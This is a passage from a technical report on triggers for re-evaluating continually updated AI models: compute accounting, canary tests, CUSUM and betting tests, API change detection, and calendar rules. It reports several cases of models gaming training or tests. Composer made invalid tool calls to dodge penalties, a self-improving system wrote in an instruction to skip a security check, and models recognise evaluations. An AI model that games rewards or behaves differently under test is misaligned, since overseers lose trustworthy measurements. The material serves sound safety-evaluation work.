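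A more useful threshold would depend on what the evaluators tried during the last full assessment. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required basic fine-tuning in comprehensive testing so that refusals wouldn't hide what a model could do. It also left a margin for later modifications to the model, but said their effects were very difficult to estimate.

Suppose evaluators spend 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the original training compute, fine-tuning the snapshot on dangerous tasks, and it still falls well short of the danger threshold. Less targeted updates that use less compute in total are then unlikely to push the model past the threshold. Under this trigger, the invented model would need a full re-evaluation after 300 days instead of 274 years. The trigger works only if the evaluators' data and methods were at least as effective as those in the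 later updates. It would fail in the pharmaceutical laboratory, where the model could learn from secret results that no evaluator had seen. It also would not detect a loss of refusals, which needs a different trigger.

### Gaps in the accounts

A count of training operations can miss the source of a new ability. Averaging the invented model's weights with those of another model takes a few hundred billion operations and less than a second, but may add skills that took months to train. The European Commission therefore includes the training compute behind all the merged weights in the model's cumulative total. A re-testing rule should likewise add the other model's training compute to the update counter.

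Data generated by another model are harder to account for. In distillation, a weaker model learns some of a stronger model's skills by training on examples the stronger model generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the examples, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. It makes an exception for examples that are publicly accessible, because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

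Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to write a billion tokens of training examples, and the invented model uses another 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train on them. If the developer puts the examples online before training, the reported total could fall by 83%, even though the resulting model would be the same.

Deciding what compute to count is harder when a product learns from its own answers. Suppose the invented model writes 50 billion tokens a day for its users, and its developer selects 50 million of them for training. Generating all 50 billion takes 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, more than 300 times the compute used in the training step. If the rule counts every answer the developer could have selected, the model reaches the one-third threshold in about 300 days. If it counts only the training step, the model reaches the threshold in 274 years. The Commission's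 guidelines don't address answers written for customers and later reused, so a re-testing rule would have to specify in advance whether to count the compute used to write them.

When a model edits weights directly, as in the experiments by Fan and colleagues and at MIT, it uses no training tokens, so D is zero and the formula gives zero. The model instead uses compute to plan and test the edit. A developer could describe the tests as evaluations, which the Commission leaves out of the count, even though they help to choose the change. A rule should therefore treat any unexplained change in the weights as a reason to re-test, regardless of the recorded compute. The distance calculation described earlier can find such a change in about a minute.

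A simple running total of compute can trigger an unnecessary re-test when the developer restores an earlier copy of the model. If that copy is the one that was evaluated, the old assessment applies again, but the total still includes the discarded updates. The developer can avoid this by saving the total with each copy and restoring both together.

A developer could still game the trigger by resetting the count to zero whenever it gives the model a new version number. Several companies that modify a model in turn could also each stay below the limit. If three companies each use 30% of the original training compute, they use 90% in total, but none of them crosses one-third. The Commission gives no method for adding up modifications by different companies. To close this gap, each company would have to pass the count on with the weights, and the count would have to restart only after a full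 re-evaluation. The new count should include the updates made during that testing, so for the invented model it would begin at 5.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the compute used for 28 updates.

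## Triggers based on small tests repeated after each update

A canary evaluation runs a small, cheap test set on the model after every update. The model is due a full re-evaluation when its scores move too far from those of the evaluated snapshot. These tests measure the model's behavior directly, which distance and compute do not. In the stress test by Lu and colleagues, a model became far more harmful while its distance from the safe weights barely changed. Putting a few dozen malicious questions to each version would have exposed the change.

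Small tests give noisy scores, and a re-testing trigger set without accounting for this noise will either miss gradual changes or repeatedly raise false alarms. The developer also handles these tests every day, which makes them easier to game than a full assessment.

### Building the test set

A canary for CodeBot, Barez's hypothetical coding assistant, would test a sample of the behaviours that CodeBot's original assessment covered. It would also include open-ended questions unrelated to code, because emergent misalignment shows up in answers to such questions.

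| Test items | How a program grades them | Change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware, plain and disguised | A classifier labels each answer as a refusal or as help | More help |
| Ordinary coding tasks | A scanner looks for known security flaws | More flaws |
| Open questions unrelated to code | A classifier labels each answer as harmful or harmless | More harmful answers |
| Short exploitation exercises | The exploit works in a sealed test machine or it doesn't | A higher score |

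In the exploitation exercises, a higher score is the cause for concern. Developers usually use software tests to look for regressions, meaning lower scores, but a gate that blocks only regressions would let through a model that had become better at breaking into computers.

Refusals can hide such a gain. If CodeBot refuses every exploitation exercise, its score stays at zero however much it has learned. The developer could briefly fine-tune a copy of each new version to stop it refusing, and run the exercises on the copy. The fine-tuning takes seconds, so the developer can repeat it after every update. The exercises should also be ones the snapshot sometimes solves, because a modest improvement may not show up on a task it never solves, and no improvement can show up on one it always solves.

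An agent that uses tools can finish a task correctly and still break rules along the way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) therefore recommends judging releases on process as well as outcome, for example by counting how often the agent violates its constraints.

Grading has to be automatic, since nobody can read thousands of answers a day, and the classifier that does it has to stay the same. If the developer improves the classifier mid-year, the scores change even if the model hasn't, and the developer then has to grade the snapshot's saved answers again with the new version.

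Reusing the same test items after each update makes scores comparable over time, but the items can leak into training data. Rotating the items makes them harder for the model to learn, though one month's set may be more difficult than the last. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. A developer who has kept the snapshot of the earlier model can run the fresh items on it too, so that both models are tested at the same difficulty.

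### Counting the requests whose outcome changes

An average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an update makes CodeBot answer 12 requests out of 1,000 that it used to refuse, and refuse 8 that it used to answer. The refusal rate falls by only 0.4 points, but the outcome has changed for 2% of requests. The drift statistic that Abbas and colleagues propose measures this second number:

D<sub>t,t+1</sub> = Pr[ g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x) ]

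Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives, and g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The developer estimates the probability on the persistent test set. If the estimate is above zero, someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. A value above zero isn't a failure, because an update may change outcomes for the better.

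Abbas and colleagues note that the statistic can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. If CodeBot used to describe a vulnerability in general terms and now supplies a working exploit, both count as answering, so D is zero. They recommend pairing the statistic with task-specific scoring of the answers. They report no experiments with the proposal.

The statistic needs two adjustments before it can be used as a trigger. It compares consecutive versions, so it has the moving baseline described at the start. A re-testing rule should use D<sub>0,t</sub> instead. The statistic also counts ordinary randomness as change. If CodeBot refuses a borderline request nine times in ten, two runs of the same weights will disagree about it 18% of the time. The developer should run the snapshot twice and treat the disagreement between the two runs as the noise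 level.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the snapshot complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a rise to 3% would matter. Two kinds of error are possible. The significance level is the chance of declaring a change when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of prompts for each version is roughly

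n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) ] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

where p<sub>0</sub> is 0.01 and p<sub>1</sub> is 0.03. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives 765 and a slightly more exact version gives 768, so the test takes about 770 prompts per version. With 500-token answers, the invented model needs a little over two minutes of computing for them on the hardware assumed earlier.

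Detecting a change in rarer behaviour takes far more prompts. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3% takes about 7,800 prompts per version, even though the ratio is still three to one. Large changes take few tests to detect, with a rise in exploitation scores from 20% to 30% needing about 290 exercises.

The prompts must also be different. Running 77 prompts ten times each gives much less information than running 770 different prompts once, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 770 answers from repeated prompts are worth about 140 independent ones.

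Classifier errors further increase the number of prompts needed. If the classifier flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones, the measured rates become 1.9% and 3.7%, and telling them apart takes roughly 1,300 prompts per version.

The developer can save effort by measuring the snapshot once, thoroughly. If its rate of harmful answers has been measured at 1% on several thousand prompts, each new version needs only about 290 prompts. A thorough measurement also reduces the risk that the snapshot's measured rate is too low by chance. With only 770 answers, that could happen, and every later comparison would use the low baseline.

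The scores can trigger a re-test under either of two rules. The first requires a re-test when the scores show a statistically significant rise. A developer can game this rule by running a tiny canary, because 100 prompts per version give only about a 17% chance of detecting the rise to 3%. The second rule requires a re-test unless the developer can rule out a rise of two points. This gives the developer a reason to run a larger canary, because the margin of error on 100 prompts is nearly three points, which would lead to constant re-testing. With 770 prompts the margin is about one point, so a model that hasn't changed will usually pass.

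### False alarms over a hundred updates

At 5% significance, each test of an unchanged model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total false-alarm rate among the tests. Keeping the total at 5% over 100 updates means testing each update at 0.05%, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.48 and raises the number of prompts to about 1,830 per version. The number grows slowly after that, reaching about 2,500 for a year of updates every five hours. The extra computing is a small problem compared with writing and protecting that many good prompts.

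A two-stage test needs fewer prompts on average. The developer runs 770 prompts after each update and tests the result at 5% significance. If it is significant, the developer runs 2,000 fresh prompts, tests at 1%, and orders a full re-evaluation only if the second result is also significant. An unchanged model fails both stages 0.05% of the time, the same rate as under Bonferroni, and the two stages together still detect a rise to 3% about 78% of the time. When nothing has changed, only one update in 20 leads to the second stage, so the average is 870 prompts per version instead of 1,830.

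### A rise of 0.05 points a day

CodeBot's refusals weakened gradually. If harmful compliance starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, it reaches 3% on day 40. Detecting the first day's rise, from 1% to 1.05%, would take about 640,000 prompts per version. The table shows the chance of detecting the drift on a given day with 770 prompts per version at 5% significance.

| Day | True rate | Compared with the previous day | Compared with the snapshot |
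|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 5% | 37% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 5% | 61% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 5% | 80% |

A comparison with the previous day raises an alarm no more often than it would for an unchanging model. A comparison with the snapshot becomes more sensitive as the drift accumulates, but it still uses only the latest day's results. By day 30, those are 770 of the more than 23,000 answers the developer has collected.

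### Tests that accumulate evidence

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, each harmful answer adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and each harmless answer adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. The score never goes below zero:

S<sub>n</sub> = max( 0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + x<sub>n</sub> )

where x<sub>n</sub> is the amount for the n-th answer. The trigger fires when S reaches a threshold h. At a compliance rate of 1%, the harmless answers pull the score back to zero faster than the harmful ones raise it. At 3% the score climbs by about 1.3 for every 100 prompts.

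With a threshold of h, the average number of prompts before a false alarm is at least e<sup>h</sup>. If the developer runs 100 prompts a day and accepts one false alarm a year, h is ln(36,500), or about 10.5. A sudden jump in the rate to 3% then sets off the trigger after about eight days. In the slow-drift example, with 770 prompts a day and h at 12.5, the score begins to climb once the rate passes 1.8% and reaches the threshold around day 24. By then the rate is 2.2%, and comparing a single day's results with the snapshot would still miss the drift about half the time.

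An ordinary test fixes the number of prompts in advance, and checking the results early and often raises the false-alarm rate. An always-valid test lets the developer check the results after every answer and stop at any time without this problem. It works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the gambler's money reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues, so declaring a change at 20 units gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

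In the running example, the gambler's money triples after each harmful answer and shrinks by 2% after each harmless one. If the true rate of harmful answers is 3%, the gambler needs about 230 prompts on average to reach 20 units.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind for models that change after certification. An automatic scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by

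[ 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ] / e<sup>ε</sup>

where b is the score of the baseline model's answer, b′ is the score of the new model's answer, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores to bet on. The tolerance ε sets how large a change the auditor is willing to ignore. Dividing by e<sup>ε</sup> works like a fee on each bet, so that changes smaller than the tolerance don't pay.

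Richter and colleagues tried this test on three open models of seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to remove their safety training, saved ten copies of each along the way, and measured how toxic the answers were. For the copies closest to the original Llama 3 model, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for more damaged copies. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

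They also trained Llama 3 on groups of unrelated tasks. The test detected all five resulting models when its tolerance was set to the difference that new sampling settings alone produce. The model that differed most from the original in toxicity had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It differed more than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less, which is a good reason to test behaviour that an update wasn't meant to affect.

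An always-valid test works well for comparing one version with the snapshot, but less well for a long series of updates, because the gambler loses money while nothing is happening. In the simple version with 100 prompts a day, the gambler loses so much over 30 uneventful days that a jump to 3% takes another 23 days to detect, compared with about eight for CUSUM. Starting a new game after each update avoids this, but every game then has its own 5% false-alarm rate. The network φ that Richter and colleagues use can learn to bet less when nothing is changing, but it learns from all earlier answers, so old data would probably slow its response to a late change.

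### Cursor's test gate

Cursor uses such a gate in a live product, running tests before each release of its coding model, Composer. The tests include the company's own CursorBench, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how many test items there are or how large a drop counts as a significant regression. The tests are meant to maintain product quality, and they mention no safety tests among them.

The post also describes two faults that the model learned from user feedback. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and training originally discarded examples with invalid calls. The model therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

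In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model was never penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the share of responses containing an edit fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

The drift statistic from *RADE* would be suited to detecting the second fault, because the type of outcome changes from an edit to a question. But comparing each version only with the one before could still have missed the decline if it happened in small steps. The broken tool calls would be harder to catch with a fixed test set, because they appeared on tasks the model predicted it would fail, and a test set may contain few of those.

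Live traffic can reveal much smaller changes than a canary can. In a comparison on real users, one set of Composer updates increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Detecting differences that small requires a very large number of interactions. The drawback for safety is that users are already talking to the new version while the developer collects the data.

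### Detecting silent changes through an API

An outside auditor usually reaches a model through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests, and may not know when the model has been updated. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a comparison of two samples of text. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference model and from the API, then counts the positions where each pair of answers has the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources, the two models differ.

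With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were compressed or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with passages from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced with the weights Meta had released.

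Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to its first output token. The paper compares this test with two older approaches on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. The accuracy in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

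| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The first method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also found 37 suspected changes in hourly checks of 189 real endpoints over more than four months. Nobody has confirmed these changes, since two of the companies contacted didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method works only where the API returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

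Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They search for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the weights makes one of the two words stop appearing. Five such prompts with three answers each gave an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. They found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a model replacement in the provider's public change log.

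An auditor who holds a copy of the snapshot can also use a test described in *DiFR* (2025). For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then checks where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

All these methods detect whether a model has changed, so for a model that learns every day, they would trigger re-testing after practically every update. Their sensitivity also depends on how far the weights have moved. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found low-rank updates much harder to detect than full retraining, because one step moved the weights thousands of times less. Yet low-rank updates can produce emergent misalignment. Chauvin and colleagues propose using alerts from their test to prompt more thorough investigations. This works well for a model that is supposed to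 stay fixed between declared updates, where any alert means that the developer's records are incomplete.

Even for that purpose, the monitoring of live endpoints could miss gradual drift, because it compared each 24-hour window with the one before it. A change can also be harder to detect when a provider sends only part of its traffic to a different model. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 complete substitutions in its tests, with no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. But when only 10% of requests went to the substitute, the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) had a power between 0.33 and 1.00 with 200 queries, depending on the model and prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a test that finds no difference doesn't certify that the model is the right one.

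### Passing the canary without staying safe

Canary items can get into the learning stream even if the developer keeps its own test traffic out. Users paste questions from public benchmarks into chatbots, and a model that learns from those conversations will improve on the benchmark without becoming safer elsewhere. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's scores on old and new items with the snapshot's. If the model has improved only on the old items, it has probably learned the test.

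Choosing among updates has a similar effect even without a leak. Suppose every candidate update has a true harmful compliance rate of 3%, and the canary has an 80% chance of catching each one. If the developer discards the failures and tries again, the chance that at least one candidate passes by luck is 67% with five candidates and 89% with ten. The developer may believe the canary is working, since it has rejected most of the bad updates. A rule should therefore require the developer to record every attempt and to test the chosen candidate again on prompts that were not used to choose it.

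*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, cites a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while external measures of correctness fell. It also describes an experiment in which researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that such a system used to improve itself. The system added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. The experiment changed the system's instructions, not its weights, but a canary test whose results feed back into learning could do similar damage.

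A model may also recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often detect evaluations, and provides a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular benchmark. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano describes the same problem in training. The model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, so Cursor tries to make its training environments resemble a user's computer as closely as possible.

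Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap", a difference in how often they complied between the two settings, of more than 1%. It also cites a 2026 finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. These findings are reassuring about the models studied, but a one-point gap would hide half of a rise from 1% to 3%.

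Recognition of test prompts is less of a problem for a canary when it stays steady than when it grows. If the snapshot and the current model both behave a little better on prompts they recognise as tests, much of the bias cancels out in the comparison. But suppose the snapshot recognised no test prompts, while the current model recognises two-thirds of them and refuses all of those. Its harmful compliance in ordinary use could have tripled from 1% to 3%, and the canary would still show 1%. Measuring recognition alongside the canary, on the snapshot and on each new version, would show whether recognition is growing.

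### Secret, fresh and realistic items

If an outside auditor keeps the test items secret, the developer can't train on them in advance. But once the auditor sends them through the API, they are in the developer's logs, and if the model learns from its traffic, they may also enter the training data. Asking the developer to leave them out would reveal which requests are tests. A developer that can identify the auditor's requests could answer them with an older model, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list a similar evasion among the limits of their method. The auditor can send the requests from ordinary accounts and use each item once, but at 770 prompts a day, this requires about 281,000 new prompts a year.

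Fresh items solve the problem of learned answers if someone can produce enough of them. A program can rewrite old prompts, but variations on one request, like repeated questions, are not independent tests. CUSUM makes it easier to produce enough items because it can work with 100 prompts a day. An auditor could also use most items only once and repeat a small fixed set, though the fixed set will eventually leak.

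The best way to keep a model from recognising tests is to use real users' requests. The developer can copy a sample of past requests, run them on both the snapshot and the current model, and grade the answers without showing them to anyone. However, harmful requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, finding 770 takes 7.7 million conversations, or about eight days of traffic for a service with a million a day. The sample also raises privacy problems and only covers misuse that people have already tried.

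Combining these methods would cover more than any one alone. The developer could run a large fixed set and a sample of replayed traffic after every update, while an outsider sends a smaller set of secret test items at unpredictable times. If the outsider's results are consistently worse, the developer's own tests are no longer reliable.

### How well a canary predicts the full assessment

A canary is useful as a trigger only if its scores change when the results of a full evaluation would change. Richter and colleagues suggest using their test to screen for changes before a full evaluation, but they didn't check whether it predicts the full evaluation's results. They say that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, and that behaviour such as deception or deliberately performing badly on a test is hard to score from single answers.

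The link between canary results and expert red-teaming is probably closest for refusals, because both check whether the model complies with harmful requests. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier also reduced refusals enough for a small test to detect. But experts adapt their attacks to the model, so a canary built from last year's jailbreaks may show no change while a new attack succeeds. The fragile models of Bakman and colleagues show that passing now doesn't guarantee passing after the next update, so the canary has to be run after every update.

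Dangerous capabilities are harder to cover with small tests. An expert assessment may involve days of work with the model on a long task, such as planning an attack on a network, while a small test has to use short exercises that a program can grade. A model could get better at combining steps without getting better at any single step, and the tests could miss this. It could also get better at the short exercises but still be unable to finish the long task, which would cause a false alarm.

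Measuring how often a canary misses a change would take many full re-evaluations. The canary would have to catch 29 changes in a row that experts would find before a developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such changes. If the model changes in an important way once a year, that would take 29 years. Deliberately damaged copies, like those Richter and colleagues made, can provide cases faster, but they only test whether the canary catches the kinds of damage people thought to create.

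Developers should run some full re-evaluations at random times, regardless of the small test's results, because if they re-test only after it raises an alarm, they will never discover the problems it misses. Whenever experts find a new problem, the developer can run the small test on the old and new snapshots of the model and, if the scores don't differ, add items for that problem.

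## Triggers based on elapsed time

A calendar trigger requires a full re-evaluation once a set number of days, such as 182, has passed since the last evaluated snapshot, regardless of what has happened to the model since then. Applying it doesn't require anyone to examine weights, compute or behaviour.

Elapsed time is a proxy for changes that tend to accumulate after a model is assessed. Some are updates to the weights, and others happen outside them, as users find better prompts, connect the model to better tools and share ways around its refusals. A model can become more dangerous than its assessment suggests even if its weights never change. Triggers based on distance or compute don't detect these outside changes.

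### From three months to six at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example of a calendar trigger. In addition to the rule on effective compute, the 2023 version required an evaluation every three months to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

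The new version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic says in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. This concern is reasonable. If a full assessment takes four weeks, quarterly testing takes up 16 weeks of the year and half-yearly testing eight. A rushed assessment that underestimates a model also restarts the interval, so the error can go uncorrected until the next round. But this is the company's own explanation for missing its deadline, and a three-day overrun doesn't by itself justify adding three months to the interval.

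Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the six-month limit because there was no metric for gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools). Anthropic also asked its evaluators to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round.

A forecast of how quickly a model's capabilities will grow could set the interval between tests. Suppose a model scores 40 on a dangerous-capability test, the danger threshold is 60, and evaluators expect a gain of 2.5 points a month. The model would reach the threshold in eight months, so testing every six months leaves a two-month margin. If the model scores 50, it would reach the threshold in four months, and a six-month interval would be too long. The forecast is the weak point of this method, and Anthropic has called these estimates open research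 questions.

### A limit that depended on "routine" checks

Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment and would begin comprehensive testing if six months of improvements had accumulated. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted when that version came out, objected that "routinely" was undefined and asked for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

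A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already said this. The critic answered with an example in which preliminary checks are two months apart. A check at 5.5 months finds that the six-month limit hasn't passed, and the next check comes at 7.5 months. If checks are c months apart, testing might not start until almost 6 + c months.

The critic was right about the wording, though both sides agreed that Anthropic intended a gap of no more than six months. The critic mainly objected that vague wording makes it hard to say what a company has committed to. Version 2.2 still used the word "routinely" seven months later.

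Another participant pointed out that the old rule seemed to set a deadline for finishing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, while the new one concerned when to start them. A calendar rule should specify both the start and the deadline. Version 2.2 partly did so by saying that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month.

### Risk reports in place of scheduled re-tests

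The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and gives evaluation results for each, but it can analyse similar models together. The policy doesn't require new tests of every model each time, so a model could go through several reports without a full re-evaluation. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

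A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If such reports covered the invented model every six months, and the model was updated daily, the latest published description could be about 212 updates old by the time the next report appeared.

An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, which would include publishing its reports on time. It is harder to establish whether the reports are accurate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that they still rely largely on the company's own statements, and that independent review of their content is mandatory only under narrow conditions.

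### The six-month update in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* links testing to elapsed time more directly. It is part of a voluntary code that providers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. Each update must be based on a full risk assessment, but signatories needn't repeat parts of the previous one that are still appropriate.

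A provider can skip the six-month update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. (Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools it can use.)
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

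The first exception makes sense for a frozen model but is hard to apply to one that learns. A provider that updates its model daily can't know whether the model's capabilities and propensities have changed unless it tests them. If it relies on a canary to decide whether the exception applies, the time-based trigger no longer protects against changes the canary misses.

The second avoids a full assessment of a model that is about to be replaced. However, providers often keep older models in service, and those that continue to learn still need their own re-tests.

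The Code also lists elapsed time as one possible trigger for lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, between full assessments. Other events can require an earlier update to the report, so six months is only the longest gap the Code normally allows between updates.

### What can happen in six months

If a model is updated daily and tested every six months, about 182 versions go untested between tests. If a harmful shift is equally likely to occur on any day, the next test starts an average of 91 days later. If that test takes four weeks, the average wait for a result is 119 days.

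The chance that a harmful shift occurs at all depends on the risk per update. If each of n updates independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For p = 0.1% and n = 182, this is about 17%. Users would then spend an average of about 31 days a year with an undetected harmful version, assuming that each re-test is instantaneous, finds every shift and leads to a repair. Testing every three months would reduce this to about 16 days but require twice as many tests.

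Testing every six months is also slow to detect gradual drift. In the earlier example, CodeBot's rate of harmful compliance passed 3% on day 40, and it would reach about 10% before a scheduled test detected the drift. The CUSUM chart needed about 24 days to detect it.

A fixed interval protects less when the model is updated more often. Assuming a 0.1% risk per update, the table shows how short the interval must be to keep the chance of a harmful shift at 17%.

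| Time between updates | Updates in six months | Chance of a harmful shift in six months | Interval that keeps the chance at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 26 | 2.6% | 3.5 years |
| One day | 182 | 17% | 6 months |
| Five hours | 874 | 58% | 38 days |
| Two hours | 2,184 | 89% | 15 days |

The long interval for weekly updates ignores new tools and prompting methods, which continue to improve however rarely the developer changes the weights. To find the number of updates that keeps the chance below some limit q, rearrange the formula:

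n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

A limit of 5% allows 51 updates. The invented model would reach that limit in 51 days, but a model updated every five hours would reach it in about 11 days, less time than a four-week assessment takes.

These calculations depend on p, which nobody knows. If a perfect re-evaluation after 182 updates finds no harmful shift, it shows with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1.6%. At that rate, a harmful shift would be almost certain within the next six months. Showing that p is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 updates without a harmful shift, or more than eight years of daily updates. A developer therefore has to choose the first interval largely by judgement, and should make it shorter when the model is close to a danger threshold.

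### Counting updates instead of days

A rule could instead require a full re-evaluation after a fixed number of updates, such as 182. Re-evaluations would then become more frequent as updates did. If a model received no updates for two months, a calendar trigger would still count those 60 days toward the next re-evaluation, but the update count would stay the same.

But updates vary in size, and the table's constant risk of 0.1% per update is unlikely to hold when the developer divides the same data differently. A developer that splits each day's 50 million tokens into five small updates uses up the allowance five times as fast, even if the model learns much the same things. A developer could also easily game the rule by combining each week's data into one update of 350 million tokens. This would reduce the count from 182 to 26 in six months, so the developer would go three and a half years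 without a re-test.

A count of updates is also harder to verify than elapsed time. An outsider needs the developer's update log, or has to monitor the model through its API and infer when the weights changed. The methods described earlier can reveal undeclared changes, but they don't detect every small update and may count several close together as one. The count also leaves out anything that happens outside the weights.

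Combining a time limit with an update limit addresses some of the weaknesses of each. If a re-test is due after six months or 182 updates, whichever comes first, a frequently updated product is tested sooner, and a rarely updated one still cannot go more than six months without a re-test. A developer that merges its updates can delay the re-test only until the six-month limit.

### What a date can and cannot guarantee

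Anyone who knows the date of the last assessment can tell whether the next one is overdue, without access to weights, training logs or user conversations. But the developer must state which version the evaluators tested and when they took the snapshot, because the results can be older than the publication date.

A developer also can't delay a calendar date, though it can keep distance low with a penalty term or keep a canary score steady with test-specific training. Unlike the triggers discussed so far, a calendar trigger sets a maximum delay before the next test if someone enforces the deadline, even for kinds of change that nobody thought to measure. The rule needs to define a full re-evaluation, or the developer could restart the clock with a few automated tests.

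A fixed schedule is only weakly related to risk, because it triggers re-tests equally often for a model that has learned nothing dangerous and for one that has changed completely. If each update has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful shift, about 83% of six-month re-evaluations of the invented model would find no new harmful shift. In the other 17%, the test would come an average of three months after the shift.

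A developer that knows the test date could also prepare for it by delaying risky updates until the assessment is over, or by strengthening refusals in the two weeks beforehand. The evaluators would then accurately describe a version that differed from the ones people had used for most of the previous six months.

### Random dates

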